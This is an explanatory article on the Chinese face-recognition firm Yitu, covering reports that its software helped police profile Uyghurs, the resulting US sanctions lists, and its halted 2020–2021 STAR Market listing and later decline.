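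The only evidence of Zhu's views on privacy is Yitu's conduct. Its headquarters had lifts without buttons, which read people's passes and took them to their permitted floors. Cameras tracked everyone in the building, and a large screen identified anyone who looked at it and played back their recent movements. Yitu was evidently happy for a visiting journalist to see all this.

In November 2017, Human Rights Watch said that the "Police Cloud", a set of databases that combine many kinds of personal information, was designed to track activists, dissidents and ethnic minorities. Daily Sabah wrongly reported this as a statement about Yitu's Dragonfly Eye. Face recognition could supply data to a system like the Police Cloud, but the quotation is not evidence about Yitu's product.

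Wang Shengjin, a face-recognition expert at Tsinghua University, suggested that Chinese people may care more about safety than privacy when the two conflict. In a Sixth Tone article that described Yitu's work for the police at the Qingdao beer festival, Shanghai lawyer Liu Chunquan argued against collecting biological information on a large scale. Yitu did not immediately respond to the magazine's request for comment.

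### Software that looks for Uyghurs

On 14 April 2019, the New York Times reported that Chinese police were using face recognition to pick out Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in the north-west. According to Hong Kong Free Press' summary of the findings, *Authorities using facial recognition tech track Uighur Muslims across China* (2019), the software sorted people by whether they looked Uyghur and kept records of their movements, including in wealthy cities far from Xinjiang such as Hangzhou. One city in central China had run the check 500,000 times in a month. Experts told the Times it was the first known case of a government deliberately using AI for racial profiling.

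Some of the evidence came from police purchasing documents. Almost two dozen police departments in 16 provinces and regions had sought the technology since 2018, according to The China Project's *‘Automated racism’* (2019). Police in Shaanxi province wanted cameras that could tell "Uyghur/non-Uyghur attributes" apart.

This is a different task from the ones Yitu was known for. The program labels everyone who walks past instead of looking for a particular person, and someone has to train it on pictures sorted by ethnicity. It would also make many mistakes. In a hypothetical city where one passer-by in 1,000 is Uyghur, a program that is right 99 percent of the time would, over 500,000 scans, correctly flag 495 Uyghurs and wrongly flag 4,995 other people. But the main objection would apply even to a program that made no mistakes, which would be worse because it would identify every Uyghur it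 scanned.

The Times named Yitu among the companies behind the software, along with Megvii, SenseTime and CloudWalk, but did not specify which company built what, or for which police force. Yitu is not known to have answered the report. China's Ministry of Public Security did not respond to the Times. The Chinese government denies mass detention in Xinjiang and describes the camps as training centres that combat extremism.

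### Three American lists

Six months later, on 9 October 2019, the US Commerce Department added Yitu and 27 other organisations to its Entity List through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019). Exporters need a licence to send US goods and technology to organisations on the list. Twenty of the 28 were police bodies in Xinjiang, including a police college, and the other eight were companies. The Bureau gave the same reason for listing all 28, that they were implicated in abuses during a campaign of "repression, mass arbitrary detention, and high-technology surveillance" against Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities. It accused the companies of "enabling" this and said nothing specific about Yitu.

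The legal test requires only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation is involved in such activities or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials can add a name by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Nobody may now send Yitu any item covered by US export rules without a licence, which the Bureau refuses by default for most items. Other companies can still buy from Yitu. The law firm Baker McKenzie, in *US Government Adds 28 Chinese Entities*, thought this was the first use of the list against companies over alleged human rights abuses that did not otherwise involve goods under US export control.

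In December 2021, the U.S. Department of the Treasury said in *Treasury Identifies Eight Chinese Tech Firms* that Yitu had been involved in developing face recognition that "looks exclusively for Uyghurs" and that formed part of China's growing camera networks. It also said that Yitu had set up an overseas office to sell surveillance technology to foreign police.

The second charge fits Yitu's public statements about its expansion abroad, and Malaysian police were already a customer. The first charge is more serious, and its wording closely follows accounts of the 2019 Times article. The Treasury may have had undisclosed evidence of its own, but without seeing it, outsiders have reason to be cautious about treating the newspaper and the Treasury as independent sources. The Treasury named no product, contract or police force in Yitu's case, whereas it said Megvii had made software that could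 recognise Uyghurs and automatically alert the authorities.

This measure forbids Americans to buy or sell Yitu's publicly traded securities. The South China Morning Post's *US sanctions DJI and AI firms including Megvii* described it too broadly as a bar on taking financial stakes, since it does not cover private shares. Yitu had no publicly traded shares at the time, so the ban mattered mainly for any future listing. The ban names the holding company, Yitu Limited. According to Mondaq's *US Expands Sanctions Targeting Chinese Technology Companies*, it does not automatically cover companies that a named firm owns.

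In January 2024 the Pentagon added Yitu to its list of "Chinese military companies", as Biometric Update's *Megvii, Yitu among companies slapped with fresh U.S. sanctions* reported. The definition is broad and isn't limited to weapons makers. It covers companies that operate directly or indirectly in the United States and either are affiliated with Chinese military or security bodies or contribute to "military-civil fusion", China's policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. No published explanation of how Yitu met these conditions has been found.

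At first the list did little beyond damaging reputations, but it now has legal force, as WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026) explains. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not sign, renew or extend contracts with listed companies. From 30 June 2027 it also may not buy products that include their goods or services, with an exception for components. Yitu has no known business with the Pentagon.

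Yitu appears to remain on all three lists in 2026. The Treasury confirmed in December 2021 that Yitu was still on the Entity List, and no later removal from that list or the Treasury's is known. The Pentagon removed six companies from its list in January 2025, including Megvii, according to Crowell & Moring's *New Year, Updated List* (2025). It removed ten more in June 2026, but not Yitu.

Neither Zhu nor Yitu is known to have replied publicly to any of the three measures. The closest thing to a defence came from China's Foreign Ministry, which responded to the 2026 Pentagon update by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and discriminating against Chinese businesses. Even if justified, that complaint about American motives doesn't settle whether Yitu's software picked out Uyghurs.

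### What a supplier answers for

Fortune reported in October 2018 that Yitu's rivals SenseTime and Megvii disclaimed responsibility for how customers used their technology, on the grounds that they were suppliers and did not make the rules. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher then at Oxford, answered that the excuse of "just producing a tool" had not worked "since we started sharpening stones". There is no record of Zhu using this defence, but the dispute over Yitu also depends on whether suppliers are responsible for how customers use their technology.

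The suppliers have a point when the tool is general. A program that finds a wanted man can also find a dissident, and the company that wrote it may never learn whom the police searched for. The company can still choose its customers and set conditions of sale. The defence is much weaker for a program that labels people as Uyghur. Police have few uses for such a label other than treating Uyghurs differently, and a company that trains a program to produce it can hardly claim that it didn't foresee this use.

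How to judge Yitu depends almost entirely on whether it built that function and, if so, whether the police had asked for it. The company worked closely with the police. By Zhu's account, it won its first contract by meeting a target that a police chief had set, and it saw police data as a way to improve its algorithms. On its website, as quoted by Sixth Tone, Yitu boasted that it had established the world's largest face database, with 1.5 billion faces. This makes it harder to believe that Yitu knew nothing of what its customers wanted.

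It does not prove that Yitu wrote the software. A camera maker or another contractor could have added an ethnic label to a general face-recognition program, because the numbers such a program computes for each face usually contain information about ancestry as well as identity. A tender, manual or test report showing the label in a Yitu product would largely settle the question against the company. If an outside contractor had added the label, Yitu would still have to say when it found out and whether it kept supplying the program.

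## The halted STAR Market listing and what followed

On 9 September 2020 Yitu hired Guotai Junan Securities, a Shanghai broker, to prepare it for selling shares in mainland China. *Yitu Joins Megvii, CloudWalk in Chinese Computer Vision Firms' Rare IPO Dreams* (Zhang, 2020) gives this date, citing a notice from the securities regulator's Shanghai office. Yitu applied to the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, which can admit loss-making companies. The exchange accepted the application on 4 November, which meant only that its review could begin. The timing was poor because a day earlier the exchange had halted the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's payments affiliate, which would have been the largest ever.

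Yitu wanted to raise 7.505 billion yuan, or about $1.1 billion, nearly three times the known investment in it since 2013. More than half was for chips and related hardware, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *AI unicorn Yitu Tech mulls raising RMB7.5 bln via CDRs* (2020). Chip designs would get 2.318 billion yuan (the article prints "million", evidently a slip), a new AI computing system 1.07 billion, and "edge" computing, which runs the software close to the camera, 811 million.

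### Receipts instead of shares

Yitu's parent is a Cayman Islands company whose shares are registered abroad under foreign law, so mainland investors would buy Chinese depositary receipts (CDRs) instead of shares. Yitu would issue up to 36.41 million new shares to a depositary, a financial institution that holds them on investors' behalf. The depositary would issue eight receipts for each share, about 291 million in all, to be traded in Shanghai. If Yitu raised the full amount, a share would cost about 206 yuan and a receipt about 26.

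Yitu could have issued ordinary shares instead of CDRs. The exchange's review rules let qualifying companies registered abroad issue either, and the chipmaker SMIC, another Cayman company, had sold ordinary shares in Shanghai in July 2020. Yitu could also have moved its ownership to a mainland company, but that would have required new agreements with all its foreign investors. It is unclear why Yitu preferred CDRs to shares. It expected to be only the second company to list CDRs on the STAR Market, after the scooter maker Ninebot.

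The parent had two classes of share. Class A shares, the kind behind the receipts, carried one vote each and class B shares carried ten, except on certain matters set out in the company's articles. If class B makes up a fraction *b* of all shares, its holders have this fraction of the votes:

$$\frac{10b}{10b+(1-b)}=\frac{10b}{1+9b}$$

Holders of class B shares amounting to 20 percent of the company would therefore cast 71 percent of the votes, and a stake above one-eleventh, about 9 percent, would give them a majority. Founders usually hold such shares, so Zhu may well have controlled Yitu, alone or with Lin. But this is an inference, because neither Xinhua Silk Road nor Fu reports who held the class B shares or how much of the company Zhu owned.

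### Fast growth and large losses

The prospectus covered three and a half years. In the table, the full-year figures for revenue, research and losses come from Fu, and the gross margins (the percentage of sales left after the direct cost of the goods) come from Xinhua Silk Road. The other figures for 2020 come from Momentum Works, a Singapore consultancy that posted extracts from the accounts.

| Million yuan | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | First half of 2020 |
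|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 68.7 | 304.3 | 716.8 | About 380 |
| Research and development | 101 | 291 | 657 | More than revenue |
| Net loss | 1,168.5 | 1,168.4 | 3,647.1 | About 1,300 |
| Gross margin | 57% | 55% | 64% | 81% |

In *KEY STAT*, Wu gives revenue of $57 million and a loss of $190 million for the first half of 2020, which agree with the figures above. Wu also gives a loss of $54 million for 2019, but Fu's figure is about $544 million at the exchange rate Wu used for that year's revenue, so Wu's figure is probably missing a digit.

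Between 2017 and 2019, Yitu's revenue grew more than tenfold and its research spending about six and a half times. Of its 1,507 employees in mid-2020, 837 worked in research and development, and salaries made up half of its costs. Yitu received 65 million yuan in government subsidies in the first half of 2020, equal to about a sixth of its revenue for that period.

The public sector's share of Yitu's revenue fell from 89.5 percent in 2019 to 58.5 percent in the first half of 2020, while the share from outside China rose from 14.5 to 39.8 percent. Foreign sales were about 104 million yuan in all of 2019 and about 151 million in the next six months, so Yitu's foreign business was growing quickly after the US sanctions of October 2019. Some of that business depended on a few buyers. Indonesia's Salim Group alone accounted for 10.9 percent of revenue.

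Momentum Works thought Yitu was a system integrator, a business that assembles other firms' equipment for a customer, because hardware and software sold together made up 61 percent of revenue. The margins make this doubtful. CloudWalk, a rival that resold many servers, had a gross margin of only 28 percent on such projects in 2020, according to 中国证券报 (2021), the China Securities Journal. Yitu's 81 percent looks more like the margin of a company selling its own software installed on hardware. Still, Yitu's business had changed a great deal since 2017, with software sold alone falling from 56 percent of revenue that year to 15 percent by 2020.

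### How a loss can arise without spending

Yitu's losses were several times its revenue, and they can't all have been cash losses. Venture funds usually buy preferred shares, which they can convert into ordinary ones. Often they can demand their money back if the company fails to list by a certain date. Because the company may have to repay them, accounting standards commonly treat these shares as debt, which the company revalues as its own value changes. If the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows, and the increase counts as a loss.

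In a hypothetical company, the founders put in 1 million yuan and investors pay 100 million for preferred shares. In its first year, the company spends 20 million more than it earns, but its value doubles, so the investors' shares are worth 200 million. The company reports a loss of 120 million, of which only 20 million is a cash loss. The other 100 million is the increase in the value of the investors' shares.

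| Million yuan | At the start | A year later | After conversion at listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 101 | 81 | 81 |
| Owed on preferred shares | 100 | 200 | 0 |
| Equity (cash minus debt) | 1 | −119 | 81 |

At the listing, the investors exchange their preferred shares for ordinary ones. This removes the debt and raises equity from minus 119 million to 81 million without anyone paying anything.

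Neither Fu nor Momentum Works says how much of Yitu's losses came from revaluation, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Yitu lost about 7.3 billion yuan from 2017 to mid-2020 on revenue of about 1.5 billion, which implies costs of about 8.8 billion. Known investment in Yitu was around $400 million, or 2.7 billion yuan, so revenue and investment together could have covered about 4.2 billion. That leaves roughly 4.5 billion yuan of costs, over 60 percent of the losses, with no visible source of cash. Loans, unpaid bills or unpublished investment would shrink the gap, but they would have to be very large to close it.

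Paying staff in shares also creates a cost without using cash, but it adds the same amount back to equity, so it can't make equity negative. Yitu's equity in June 2020 was minus 7.3 billion yuan, almost exactly the sum of its losses since 2017. Revaluation of preferred shares is therefore the most likely source of most of the missing 4.5 billion. This estimate is uncertain because losses from before 2017 are unknown, and because the biggest loss came in 2019, when no published funding round shows Yitu's value rising sharply.

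Yitu's underlying business was still unprofitable. In the first half of 2020, the company spent more on research than it earned in revenue, and it also had to pay for sales staff and administration.

### Suspended in March, withdrawn in June

The review stopped on 11 March 2021, but reports differ on whether the exchange had terminated or suspended it. Momentum Works wrote that the exchange had "terminated" the applications of both Yitu and Hesai, a maker of laser sensors for cars. Biometric Update's *Face biometrics giant Megvii approved for $925M IPO on Shanghai Star exchange*, citing China Money Network, reported that the exchange had suspended Yitu's review for three months at the request of Yitu and Guotai Junan, and that they could ask to resume it.

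The exchange suspended Yitu's application in March 2021 rather than terminating it. When a company and its broker withdraw an application, the exchange closes the case permanently, as it did with State Grid Intelligence Technology in March 2022, one day after the withdrawal. Yitu and its bankers withdrew on 30 June 2021, as Momentum Works itself later reported, which they could not have done if the exchange had closed the case in March. Part of the confusion may come from Hesai, whose notice had the same date as Yitu's March notice. Zhang (2021), in *Baidu, Bosch-Backed Hesai Photonics Halts Star Market IPO*, called Hesai's case a suspension, while 42HOW, quoting the exchange's announcement, called it a termination after a withdrawal.

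A Bloomberg report, published in the South China Morning Post as *AI firm Yitu considers shifting initial public offering to Hong Kong*, dates Yitu's withdrawal to July. The exchange probably made its formal decision a day or more after the request, which would explain the difference in dates.

### Why the listing failed

Yitu's only known explanation, reported in KrASIA's *88 tech startups ditch China IPOs in 2021 as headwinds mount*, is that it needed more time to comply with stricter listing rules. There is good evidence that the rules had tightened. In late January 2021 the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced that it might inspect applicants without warning, and in March its chairman promised "vigorous" action against "sick" companies that tried to force their way onto the market. In the first three and a half months of the year, 88 companies suspended or cancelled STAR Market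 listings. Across the mainland exchanges, 70 applications had failed by mid-March, compared with 43 in the whole previous quarter, and most of the 70 companies had withdrawn voluntarily during inspection, according to another of Wu's *KEY STAT* columns.

Yitu's trouble was probably not entirely specific to the company, since so many others withdrew at the same time, but they did not all withdraw for the same reason. Royole, which made folding phones, withdrew in February after the regulator picked it for special review. It said that some types of shareholders it had might not meet the listing requirements, according to Caixin's *Flexible-Screen Maker Royole Withdraws STAR Market IPO* (2021). Unisound, a speech-recognition company, withdrew a week later without giving a reason. Caixin's *Voice Recognition Specialist Goes Silent on STAR Market IPO* (2021) notes that a major rival had publicly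 questioned Unisound soon after it filed. Yitu had asked for time for "verifications", according to the report of its suspension. Its owners were mostly investment funds holding shares through a Cayman company. Tracing the people behind those funds would take time, but no source says that this check delayed Yitu.

In July 2021 the China Securities Journal wrote that the exchange was also paying close attention to the huge losses of Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk. The exchange had asked CloudWalk to assess whether it could stay in business and what would have to change for it to make a profit. CloudWalk replied that it expected its revenue to more than triple between 2021 and 2025, and that it expected to break even in 2025. The exchange's questions to Yitu and Yitu's answers would be better evidence than either company's accounts. Without a record of these, the best available evidence comes from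 the South China Morning Post's unnamed sources. One of them said that concerns about profitability before a listing had led Yitu to cut staff and sell businesses in early 2021. Critics often mention Yitu's dependence on government customers, but this is a weaker explanation because no source ties it to a decision by the regulator and the dependence was falling.

Wu blamed American blacklisting for the difficulties Chinese AI companies had in raising money from the public. The blacklisting could not have directly blocked a Shanghai listing, since the Entity List controls exports and the share buyers would have been in China. It could plausibly have had an indirect effect, because Yitu was seeking money to develop chips. CloudWalk had abandoned its own chip project in 2020, partly because the design fell short and partly because of restrictions on design software and trial production. A regulator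 could reasonably have doubted that Yitu would do better, but there is no evidence that any regulator raised the point.

### Four companies, two listings

The Chinese press calls Yitu, SenseTime, Megvii and CloudWalk the "four AI dragons". All four were losing money and on the Entity List when they tried to go public, so comparing them helps to separate the causes of Yitu's halted listing.

| Company | Registered in | Attempt | Result |
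|---|---|---|---|
| Yitu | Cayman Islands | STAR Market, CDRs | Withdrew in June 2021 |
| Megvii | Cayman Islands | STAR Market, CDRs | Passed the exchange's committee in September 2021, cancelled in late 2024 |
| CloudWalk | Mainland China | STAR Market, shares | Listed in May 2022 |
| SenseTime | Cayman Islands | Hong Kong, shares | Listed in December 2021 |

CloudWalk is the strongest evidence against blaming Yitu's halted listing on losses or sanctions alone. *AI upstart Cloudwalk Technology seeks an IPO at Shanghai's STAR market* (Global Times, 2021) says the exchange "accepted" CloudWalk's application on 20 July 2021. "Accepted" must mean "approved" here, because the China Securities Journal had described CloudWalk's answers to the exchange's questions the day before. The approval came three weeks after Yitu gave up. CloudWalk also had shares with extra votes, so special voting rights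 did not prevent approval either.

The clearest difference between the two companies is that CloudWalk was a mainland company selling ordinary shares. Megvii had the same foreign structure as Yitu, and 上海证券交易所's *科创板上市委2021年第66次审议会议结果公告* (2021), the exchange's record of the hearing, shows that the committee asked how Megvii would protect mainland investors at least as well as Chinese law does. The committee passed the application, which then had to be registered with the securities regulator. Strom's *Chinese AI company Megvii cancels IPO on STAR market* reports that Megvii cancelled the listing three years later, still unlisted. This suggests that the foreign structure mattered more than press coverage of Yitu usually implies. However, these are only a handful of cases, and Ninebot had listed with a foreign structure in October 2020, before the rules tightened.

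Tighter vetting is the only documented cause of the halt. Yitu's losses and Cayman structure probably made the company slow or unlikely to pass the vetting. Sanctions probably mattered least.

### Hong Kong, and the years since

In August 2021 Yitu was considering a listing in Hong Kong instead. The South China Morning Post's sources said the company could be valued at about $4 billion, two-thirds more than the $2.4 billion of its last known funding round, and could file as early as that year. They said Yitu had not ruled out another attempt in Shanghai but thought it unlikely to succeed. Yitu's managers were strengthening its chip and car businesses to justify the valuation. Yitu did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment.

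Hong Kong was also a difficult place to list. When Megvii applied there in 2019, activists and local investors petitioned the exchange to refuse it. According to Fortune (2021), Megvii gave the listing committee a 600-page document to show that its links to Xinjiang were "minimal", but eventually gave up and turned to Shanghai. In December 2021 SenseTime had to postpone its Hong Kong listing when the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, though it listed at the end of the month. The Treasury imposed the same ban on Yitu that December, which would have excluded American investors from any Hong Kong share sale. There is no record of Yitu filing in Hong Kong or applying elsewhere later. Some of the other companies that withdrew their Shanghai applications in early 2021 did eventually list, including Hesai on Nasdaq in 2023 and Unisound in Hong Kong in 2025.

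It is uncertain how far Yitu shrank. Momentum Works had "heard from the industry" that the company meant to lay off 70 percent of its staff and then try again, which would have left about 450 of the 1,507 people it employed in mid-2020. Bloomberg's report supports a reduction but gives no number, so the 70 percent remains a rumour. Bloomberg also reported that Yitu sold some of its health-care businesses to an unnamed competitor. The sale was a retreat from the field that had taken Yitu furthest from police work. One of the sources expected it to have little effect on the listing plan.

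Yan Shuicheng, a prominent scientist who had joined Yitu in 2019, also left around the time of the suspension to become chief scientist of Sea Group, an internet company in Singapore. Momentum Works took the departure of such a senior person during a listing as a sign of trouble. It may have been, but a researcher with Yan's reputation had plenty of offers.

By October 2026, people were looking back on the four dragons with nostalgia. 金融界's *谁还记得AI四小龙？* ("Who still remembers the four AI dragons?", 2026) argues that they started early but never found a profitable business model, and that newer companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu have taken their place. Even SenseTime, which had the most resources, made its 617 million yuan profit in the first half of 2026 from investment gains and the sale of subsidiaries. Excluding such items, it lost 390 million yuan.

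The last dated record that clearly names Zhu as chief executive is Zhang's article of 16 September 2020. Bloomberg mentioned him in August 2021, but only as a founder. No announcement of a resignation, a successor or a new venture has been found, so he may still run Yitu, but his position in late 2026 can't be established.
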